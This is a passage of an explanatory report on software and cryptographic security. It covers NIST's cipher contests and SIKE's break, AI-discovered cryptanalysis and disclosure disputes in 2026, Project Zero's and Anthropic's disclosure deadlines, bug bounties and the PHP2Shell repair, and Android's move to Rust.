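SIKE is also the best reason for caution about the contests. Researchers had studied SIDH for eleven years, and the theorem used to break it was 25 years old. Rainbow's score had dropped before the scheme was broken, but SIKE was still meeting its target when an attack broke it in about an hour. A stable score therefore doesn't guarantee that a scheme will withstand a new idea.

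NIST's judgment did not remove the risk either. By Bernstein's count, attackers had broken 36 percent of the entries that NIST picked for the second round, compared with 25 percent of all entries that were unbroken when NIST made its choice. This may be because attackers worked harder on the designs NIST kept. If so, some of the discarded designs may be weaker than anyone has shown. Bernstein warned in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

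A contest can also set a precise but badly chosen security target. For SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of files, NIST required 512 bits of security against one kind of attack, far more than needed to stop any attacker. Critics said this made SHA-3 slower than necessary and discouraged people from using it.

A contest mostly tests the mathematics, but attackers usually bypass cryptography rather than break it. During the AES contest, evaluators wrongly wrote that table lookups, a common way to program the cipher, were safe from attackers who measure how long the computer takes. In 2005 Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by timing its replies, although the cipher remained sound. Years of public attacks on the ciphers could not have prevented the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let strangers read secret keys from web servers' memory because OpenSSL, a widely used encryption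 library, failed to check a length.

### AI joins the contest

AI began to do this kind of codebreaking in public in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate in NIST's contest for additional signature schemes. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other attack sped up a known attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the standard ten or more. Neither affected any system in use.

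The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was still choosing its new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green also saw a difficulty with checking such results. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weakened version of the scheme and see that it recovers keys in a few hours (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026). A modest speedup like the AES result is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert must still make sure that it proves the right statement.

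On November 30 Anthropic published further work, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) judged the danger remote. She wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need a quantum computer and "computational resources of astronomical proportions", and that it did not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers.

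Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency wrote that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a fuller account in a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

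By then, the post-quantum contest had supplied replacements based on different mathematics. Both companies moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded from the episode that organizations should judge their readiness by how easily they can switch algorithms, rather than by their confidence in any one algorithm. That advice also fits what happened to SIKE.

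### Publishing, withholding and pausing

Castryck and Decru could publish everything because hardly anyone relied on SIKE. The findings of late 2026 concern cryptography already in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to them and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Software researchers often hold back details until a disclosure deadline, but replacing the internet's public-key cryptography takes years. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. However, the secrecy prevents outside experts from measuring the weaknesses in bits, so the public has to trust the companies and governments about how serious they are.

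The US government reportedly wanted to go further and pause the research itself. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had requested a pause, and wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, noted that the NSA was disputing the reports by December 8.

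The joint statement announced no pause. The companies defended their testing as the best practice of a field in which "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and cited Goldwasser in support. Goldwasser favors careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, with time to prepare protections. She opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She also has a business interest in the field, as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

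Recent cases support her on this point. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses independently. Just before Castryck and Decru posted the SIKE attack, they learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale had started working on related ideas. A pause could still ease the officials' worry by leaving less for a spy to steal. But it would not stop a rival from finding the same weakness, and defenders might then learn of it later than they did in 2026.

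## From reported flaws to fixes: disclosure deadlines and bug bounties

NIST's contests let researchers try to break a cipher before anyone depended on it. But most software flaws are found in products people already use, so attackers may exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it. Researchers have argued for decades about how long to keep a flaw secret while the software's maintainers work on a fix, and some have doubted that looking for flaws is worth the effort. In 2026 the argument became urgent because AI models were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

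### From report to installation

In PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, fixing a security flaw starts with a private report. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, asks finders to send the smallest script that triggers the problem, the PHP version and the operating system. Above all, he wants to know the impact, meaning which input an attacker controls and what they gain from it. Finders often leave this out, although it determines how serious the flaw is.

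The team then triages the report, working out whether the flaw is real, new and urgent. It tries to reproduce the flaw, looks for earlier reports of the same problem and checks it against a written policy. PHP's policy, for instance, excludes the mistake in the online shop's login form because the fault lies in the shop's program, not in the language. A confirmed vulnerability receives a CVE identifier, its entry number in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities.

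Next, developers write a patch. They have to fix every place where the same mistake occurs without breaking programs that rely on the old behavior. The project then releases the patch with an advisory so that users know what to install. The release also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong.

Installation is the last step and can take the longest. PHP's developers publish source code, but most people get PHP from an intermediary such as Debian or Red Hat, which has to prepare its own version of the fix. Willis, of Google's security research team Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the delay before intermediaries adopt a fix. Users who are slow to install the update add to the delay.

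### Full, coordinated and non-disclosure

Under *full disclosure*, the practice that Ranum opposed, the finder publishes everything at once. Users can protect themselves immediately, for example by switching off the affected feature, but attackers learn about the flaw before a patch exists. Under *non-disclosure*, the finder tells nobody, or tells only the vendor and never publishes. This keeps the details from attackers but gives up the public pressure that the full-disclosure movement relied on. *Coordinated disclosure* is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes after an agreed or announced period.

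Project Zero made the announced period a firm deadline. Google founded the team in July 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It gave vendors 90 days to ship a patch, then published the details even if the patch wasn't ready. When a vendor missed the deadline, the public could see that its customers were still exposed. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to patch it, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Microsoft objected publicly, and the next month Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors whose patch was nearly ready.

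From 2021, Project Zero also gave users time to install patches. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor shipped a patch within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. If the vendor patched the flaw on day 47, for instance, the team published on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90 and no grace period, the team published that day.

Vendors became faster at fixing the flaws that Project Zero reported. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen counted 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, of which vendors had fixed 93 percent. Fixes took 52 days on average in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. This is consistent with the deadline having worked, but there is no comparison group. Vendors might have sped up anyway, or they might have fixed Project Zero's reports first and left other flaws waiting.

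### Whether publicity speeds up patches

Economists tried to measure the effect of publicity before Project Zero existed. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that vendors responded quickly to immediate disclosure, but attacks also became more frequent. In a 2010 study of patch times, members of the same group estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

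The size of this effect depends on how researchers adjust for each flaw's severity. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the group's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than flaws only they knew about, possibly because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concluded that patches took 35 percent longer under private disclosure. However, its model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so its positive coefficient for private disclosure would normally mean that patches came sooner. The model also fit the data poorly, so the reanalysis is weak support for either side.

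Publishing an exploit before the patch seems to be a poor way to pressure vendors. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in 2019. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers got a 47-day head start on defenders, according to SC Magazine. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reported that early release did not make companies treat the fix as more urgent. A deadline may work better because the vendor can avoid the publicity by finishing the patch on time.

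### Whether flaws run out

Faster patches make users safer only if attackers would otherwise have used the flaws. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) asked whether years of finding and patching flaws had made software measurably better. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. If so, the program has so many flaws that fixing a few barely reduces the number left for attackers to find.

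The best evidence against this comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make a point of auditing their code. In 2005, Ozment estimated in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that the system's flaws were running out. A year later, Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data, covering seven and a half years and fifteen versions of the system. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62 percent were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. Half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years.

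OpenBSD is a favorable case because much of its code stayed the same for years while capable people searched it. In a program that changes quickly, new code may add flaws as fast as researchers remove old ones. Finding flaws can also have benefits that a count of the remaining flaws would not measure. In a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security argued that the real benefit comes when researchers learn from mistakes and find general solutions. Google later applied a solution of this kind when it reduced memory flaws in Android by writing new code in safer languages.

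### How often two people find the same flaw

If the supply of flaws is not running out, the case for fixing one depends on whether attackers would have found that particular flaw. Rescorla pointed out that a flaw known only to a well-meaning researcher causes no break-ins until attackers find it themselves or learn about it from a disclosure.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs on 100,000 machines and will go out of use in a year. If the researcher stays silent, there is some chance *r* that attackers find the flaw during that year and break into all 100,000 machines, so the expected number of break-ins is *r* × 100,000. If the researcher reports the flaw, the vendor patches it, but attackers learn about it from the patch and break into the machines whose owners have not installed the patch in time. If that is 10 percent of the machines, there are 10,000 break-ins. Reporting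 therefore reduces the expected harm only if *r* is above 10 percent.

The available estimates of *r* fall on both sides of that figure. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that their holders had kept secret. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of them per year. At that rate, silence leads to 5,700 expected break-ins and reporting to 10,000. But Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in 2017 that people independently rediscover 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. Silence would then lead to 15,000 to 20,000 expected break-ins, so reporting would be better.

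The two studies examined different kinds of flaws. RAND's exploits came from skilled developers who wanted them to stay secret, and RAND could detect a second discovery only if it became public. Herr and his co-authors mostly used reports to big projects such as Chrome and Android, where many people search the same code. RAND's figure is therefore probably too low for popular software. Neither study counts attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet about it.

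Rescorla's critics raised this issue at the time. Thor Lancelot Simon replied that, in his experience, others were often likely to find the same bugs he did, and Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. Cramer (2004), in *Re*, objected that Rescorla had inferred a low rate of rediscovery from the huge number of bugs in software and the small number that people discover. That inference holds only if people find bugs more or less at random.

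Whether reporting is worthwhile also depends on how long the program stays in use and how quickly people patch it. If attackers have a 5.7 percent chance of finding the flaw each year, they have an 11 percent chance of finding it within two years, which is enough to justify reporting in this example. If owners install patches quickly and only 2 percent of machines remain exposed, reporting is better even over a single year. Anything that speeds up patching makes finding flaws more useful.

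### Bug bounties and the price of a report

Companies pay bounties to encourage people to report flaws. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner compared the programs for the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190. Each program cost roughly as much as employing one full-time security researcher, who would have been unlikely to find as many flaws. Google may have gotten more for its money because it varied its rewards, with large ones for the best reports, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000.

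Besides paying rewards, a bug bounty program needs staff to check every report. Writing a convincing report used to take days of skilled work, which deterred most people who had nothing to report. AI tools have removed most of that work, but they have reduced the work of checking reports much less. Daubois writes that PHP's team takes as long to rule out an AI-written report of a crash that nobody can reproduce as it does to confirm a real bug. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, impossible to reproduce or not vulnerabilities.

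Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty program on October 1, 2026. The program had paid between $100 and $31,337 for flaws in software such as the Go programming language (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google blamed a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It pointed researchers to its other bounties and to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to Google's open-source projects. Google plans to redesign the open-source bounty program and give an update in early 2027.

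### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Good AI-generated reports also create work. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a web server. With the first flaw, if a request reached its memory limit at a specific moment, PHP could leave internal data half prepared and later treat it as valid. On one common setup with default settings, an attacker could exploit this before any of the website's own code ran. The second flaw could leave PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

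PHP's developers had known about the memory-limit problem for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs in 2024, while fixing another issue from an outside audit. The security team suspected that someone might exploit the problem but found no way to do so. It worked out several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, letting attackers crash servers or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus to choose one and could not reach it. Work stalled and restarted repeatedly over months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

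The delay ended on August 11, 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working exploit for the memory-limit problem. Calif had been auditing PHP since July 30 as part of an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on August 11, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on August 24. From August 11 onward, the repair was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. This supports the case for attack research, because a warning without an exploit had not led to a fix. But the exploit helped only because the Foundation could pay several developers to drop their other work, and the repair still took them 71 days.

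The maintainers also had to coordinate with many other organizations. Volker Dusch, who handled much of the communication, described the work to Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The team sent the patch to distributors early, helped adapt it for older, unsupported versions of PHP, and worked with companies such as Cloudflare on filters to block attacks on unpatched sites. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies that the team could not reach directly.

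On October 20, before the agreed release, the identifiers of the two flaws began to circulate online. Chainguard, a company that distributes software packages, then published patched versions more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploits justified the early release. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up, and Dusch said several of the supposed exploits he checked worked only on specially modified copies of PHP. However, Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

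After the patch came out, operators spent the day trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline (Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Two days later another flaw became public. Its patch was due in November, but Dusch considered the flaw minor by comparison and users could protect themselves by changing a setting (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On November 19 PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches completed a partial fix from October (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

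OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the company led a two-month effort by maintainers, researchers and security providers, with PHP's maintainers in charge of the fixes. OpenAI drew a general plan from the episode, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Once a flaw has been found, maintainers and researchers confirm it, build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around the fix. They then give a head start to organizations that can protect many users, bring in governments and then more distributors and operators, and keep helping after the release.

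The plan leaves some hard choices open. Each organization told about a flaw early can protect its users sooner, but it can also leak the details, as the PHP team learned. OpenAI asked for advice on this tradeoff and on how to fix old versions that no longer receive updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to.

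### A growing backlog

Figures from Anthropic suggest that PHP's experience may not be unusual. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to search important software for flaws. Six months later, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. The company said the bottleneck was its human capacity to validate findings.

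The number of candidates had reached 37,966 by November 2. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compared this with the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and called it "a staggering failure". In the eight weeks to November 2, the ledger had gained 11,813 candidates and only 15 fixes. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates. VulnCheck attributed the duplicates to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report the flaw first.

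The comparison makes the project look worse than it was, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Reviewers had checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, and the ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger also seems to omit some fixes. VulnCheck itself counted 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 patched findings, which is still only about one in eight of the disclosed flaws.

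Skipping human review leaves maintainers to check the reports. Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, launched in October, sends them findings that nobody has reviewed. VulnCheck looked at 34 such reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

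Some organizations are keeping up with fixing reported flaws. Well-known organizations published about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026). Vendors usually publish a vulnerability along with a patch, so this total probably reflects a lot of repair work as well as discovery. Large companies have staff for these repairs, while many open-source projects have only a few volunteers.

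### Shorter deadlines

Repairs were already behind when the researchers who set disclosure deadlines decided to shorten them. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set even shorter deadlines.

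| Policy | When the finder discloses a flaw |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 30 days after a patch that arrives within 90 days, otherwise on day 90 |
| Project Zero, from November 13, 2026 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | Day 30 for high and critical severity, day 45 for the rest |

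Both organizations argue that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic reports that different finders discover the same flaws more often as models improve, and that a 90-day window made sense only when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and assumes that attackers can do something similar. In the example of the 100,000 machines, this raises *r*. If attackers have a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw, staying silent leads to an expected 50,000 break-ins.

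AI also makes patches more dangerous to release. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that it is reasonable to assume they need no time. More machines are still exposed when attacks begin, so reporting a flaw does more harm than it used to. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days it allowed for installing patches, which it thinks gave users a false sense of secrecy. For now, this change gives vendors that patch early more time before publication. If a flaw is patched on day 10, Project Zero now publishes it on day 90 instead of day 40. A vendor that patches on day 83 has one week before publication instead of 30 days.

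The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden change would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their processes. The team accepted this concern and phased in the shorter deadlines. Vendors also feared that they would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. Silvanovich replied that a demanding but realistic schedule should push vendors to fix everything faster. That may be true in the long run, but in the short term a company with a fixed number of engineers still has to decide which flaws to fix first.

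Project Zero applies the same deadline to all its reports because a flaw's severity does not change how likely attackers are to find it. This reasoning leaves out how much harm attackers can do, which does depend on severity. Anthropic sets deadlines by severity and gives maintainers less time for the most dangerous flaws, even though these may be the hardest to repair. It will negotiate when a fix requires changes to critical infrastructure or a technical standard. Project Zero has also made rare exceptions, including for the processor flaw Spectre.

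Open-source maintainers have less room to speed up. Daubois acknowledged a backlog at PHP and asked for money from the businesses that rely on PHP. Anthropic concedes that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to send a suggested patch or workaround where possible and to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project. It also offers maintainers free access to its models. This help should speed up triage and the first draft of a patch. It would have done less for PHP in 2024, when the team already had several possible fixes and could not agree which to ship. The team has since begun to let a majority decide.

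The PHP repair would have missed the new deadlines. Counting from Calif's report, the 30-day deadline would have fallen on September 10 and the 60-day deadline on October 10, eleven days before the patch. For such cases, Silvanovich advises having other protections ready, such as switching off the affected code, and PHP's partners did prepare filters before the release. Publishing in September would still have exposed every site that lacked filters. But keeping the flaws secret for longer was also risky, because someone tried to exploit them before the patch came out.

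## Memory-safe languages in Android

Deadlines and bounties deal with flaws one at a time, after they are in a product. Google's Android team has tried to keep memory errors out of new code by increasingly writing it in Rust, a programming language that prevents most of them. By Google's count, memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 percent in 2025.

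### How a memory error becomes an attack

Programs written in C or C++ manage their own memory, and neither language checks that they do it correctly. Suppose a server written in C stores a user's name next to a note of whether the user is an administrator:

```c
char name[8];
char isAdmin = 0;
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves eight bytes for the name, and the last line copies in whatever the user typed, regardless of length. If `isAdmin` sits right after `name` in memory, a user who types nine letters fills the eight bytes and puts the ninth letter in `isAdmin`. The program treats any nonzero value as true, so the user becomes an administrator. This error is called a buffer overflow.

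Attackers can also use an overflow to take over the whole program. Each time a program calls a function, it stores the address of the instruction to return to afterward. An attacker who overwrites this return address decides what the program runs next. The other main kind of memory error is a *use-after-free*, in which a program frees a piece of memory and later uses it, when it may hold the attacker's data.

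### What Rust checks

Rust had its first stable release in 2015. It gives programmers about as much control over memory as C++ does, but adds checks. A running Rust program compares each array index with the array's length, so if it tried to write a ninth byte into an eight-byte array, it would stop with an error and `isAdmin` would keep its value.

Rust prevents use-after-free errors through *ownership*. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes away. Other code can borrow the data through a reference, but only if the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, can confirm that the reference will not outlast the data. This example fails the test:

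```rust
let r;
{
    let name = String::from("alice");
    r = &name;
}
println!("{}", r);
```

The owner, `name`, exists only between the inner braces, so the last line would print from memory that the program has already freed. A similar program in C++ could compile and then print whatever happened to be there. The Rust compiler rejects the Rust version, so the mistake never reaches a user. However, Sarnacki (2026) points out in *Memory Safety Absolutists* that the compiler sometimes rejects safe programs too.

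Some tasks, such as controlling hardware or calling a function written in C, do not fit these rules. Programmers put the code for them in a block marked `unsafe`, where Rust allows a few extra operations and the programmer is responsible for using them correctly. Nearly 20 percent of Rust packages contain at least one such block, mostly to call existing code in other languages, according to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*. In Android, about 4 percent of the Rust code is unsafe. Reviewers can focus on these blocks when looking for memory errors, which in C++ could be almost anywhere.

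### Mitigations and bypasses

Before Rust, software companies mostly left memory errors in place and used protections called mitigations to make them harder to exploit. László Szekeres and three co-authors reviewed these mitigations in the 2013 survey *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*. By then, attackers had found a way around each of the main ones.

| Mitigation | How it works | How attackers get around it |
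|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | The program places a secret random value in front of the return address and checks it before the function returns | Use a bad array index to write straight to the return address, skipping the canary |
| Non-executable memory | The processor won't run anything stored in memory that the program can write to | Chain together pieces of code already in the program (return-oriented programming) |
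| Address randomization | The program's code and data sit at different addresses each time it runs | Use a memory error to read an address |
| Control-flow integrity | The program checks that each jump goes to a permitted place | Change data such as `isAdmin` and leave the jumps alone |

The nine-letter name gets past all four. It stops short of the canary, adds no code, needs no address and changes no jump.

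Szekeres and colleagues listed six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both non-executable memory and address randomization, in products including Adobe Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer. In some of them, the attacker overwrote the stored length of a text string so that a script on a web page could read far past the string's end and find the addresses it needed. Hackers also broke into Chrome, then one of the most secure browsers, four times at contests in 2012.

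The mitigations still helped. An attacker who once needed only a single overflow now also needed a way to leak addresses and a chain of reusable code. According to the survey, mitigations made exploitation "much harder". The account lock in the online shop helped in the same way.

Researchers had also designed defenses that prevented memory errors outright, but hardly anyone used them. SoftBound recorded which memory each pointer could reach, and its designers proved that it caught every out-of-bounds access, but it slowed programs by 67 percent on average. Protections that slowed programs by more than about 10 percent rarely caught on, and the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize suggested a limit of 5 percent. Cyclone and CCured, two safer variants of C, required programmers to annotate their source code and did not work with existing compiled libraries. The survey called rewriting everything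 in a safe language "unrealistic" because billions of lines of C and C++ already existed and some programs, such as operating systems, needed low-level control.

### Android's results

The Android team avoided the first problem by leaving most of its old code alone, and solved the second by using Rust. The team began to prioritize memory-safe languages for new development around 2019 (Google, 2024). These include Java and Kotlin as well as Rust, which directly replaces C and C++.

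Android had 223 memory vulnerabilities in 2019 and was on course for about 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had dropped below 20 percent for the first time.

The share of memory vulnerabilities fell partly because other vulnerabilities became more common. The published figures imply that these rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. But the number of memory vulnerabilities also fell by 84 percent. Rust may not account for all of that drop, since Google was also making its old C and C++ code safer.

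Rust also seems to have made the team faster. Android's developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes. Rust changes also spent about 25 percent less time in code review and needed about 20 percent fewer revisions. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which rules out some other explanations, but the C++ changes may still have been harder, for example because more of them had to fit into old and complicated code. Even so, a defense that takes developers no extra time is very different from one that slows every program by 67 percent.

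### Why new code comes first

Memory flaws in Android fell sharply while most of its code was still in unsafe languages. According to Google, this happened because most flaws are in new or recently changed code, and people gradually find and fix the flaws in older code.

If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average before someone fixes it, the fraction that remains after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5). Of 1,000 memory flaws in a system whose developers add no new ones, about 670 remain after one year, 135 after five and 18 after ten. New code therefore has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A 2022 study of open-source projects by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which Google cites, found longer lifetimes, which reduce the ratio to 3.4. By either estimate, a team that can write a fixed amount of Rust prevents several times as many flaws by using it for new features as by rewriting five-year-old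 code.

The same arithmetic shows the limits of finding and fixing flaws. A system that gains 400 flaws a year, each lasting 2.5 years, contains about 1,000 at any time. If researchers worked twice as fast, each flaw would last 1.25 years and the total would settle at 500 for as long as they kept up the pace. If developers stopped adding flaws instead, the total would fall below 500 in less than two years and keep falling.

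No team can switch to memory-safe languages all at once, so Google simulated a gradual change. The simulated codebase doubled in size every six years, and developers took ten years to move new work to safe languages. Memory flaws fell sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

Flaws in old code disappear only because people keep looking for them, so Android's approach still depends on the kind of work that Project Zero does. The estimated lifetimes are also based only on known flaws. In May 2026 Linux developers fixed a kernel flaw dating from February 2018, which the security firm NebuSec had found with an automated system, according to a post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2026-43502* (2026). With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, only about 4 percent of flaws should last that long. If AI tools find many more flaws this old, old code was less safe than the decay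 curve suggests, although developers could then fix them.

### Is Rust a thousand times safer?

Google's boldest claim is that Android's Rust code has far fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. Vander Stoep counted one potential memory vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ in Android is close to 1,000 per million lines. The ratio is about 5,000 to 1, which Vander Stoep describes as "a more than 1000x reduction".

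The one vulnerability was CVE-2025-48530, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones that use Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, which gives programs memory. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which the program can't access, so an overflow crashes the program before it can overwrite anything else. The crash also helped Google find the flaw, but the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Phone makers don't have to use Scudo, but Google is trying to make it mandatory.

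One flaw is a very small sample, but chance alone could not account for a gap this wide. If flaws turn up at random, a count of one is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6 (the top of a 95 percent confidence interval), or 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 1/900 of the figure for C and C++.

Android's Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If its average line is one year old, the 2.5-year lifetime implies that people have found only about a third of its flaws, and the longer lifetimes in the 2022 study imply about a fifth. If they have found only a fifth, the top of the confidence interval rises to about 5 flaws per million lines, which is 200 times fewer than in C and C++.

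Other differences are harder to measure. People have searched Android's C and C++ code for many years, with tools designed to catch its typical errors. Android's developers may also have used C and C++ for riskier jobs. Vander Stoep does not say what period the C and C++ figure covers or how Google calculated it. A fair test would compare Rust and C++ code written in the same years, for similar purposes, and searched equally hard.

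In December 2025, a month after Google reported its count of one, the Linux kernel project published its first CVE entry for a flaw in Rust code. The flaw was in a driver that carries messages between parts of Android. According to the record in CVELogic's *CVE-2025-68260*, the programmers wrote in a comment beside an unsafe block that an item would always be on one particular list or on no list. They had overlooked a moment when the item could be on a temporary list instead, so two parts of the program could change the same links at once. Adding this flaw to Google's count would double the Rust figure to 0.4 per million lines, although the driver belongs to the kernel and may not be part of the 5 million lines.

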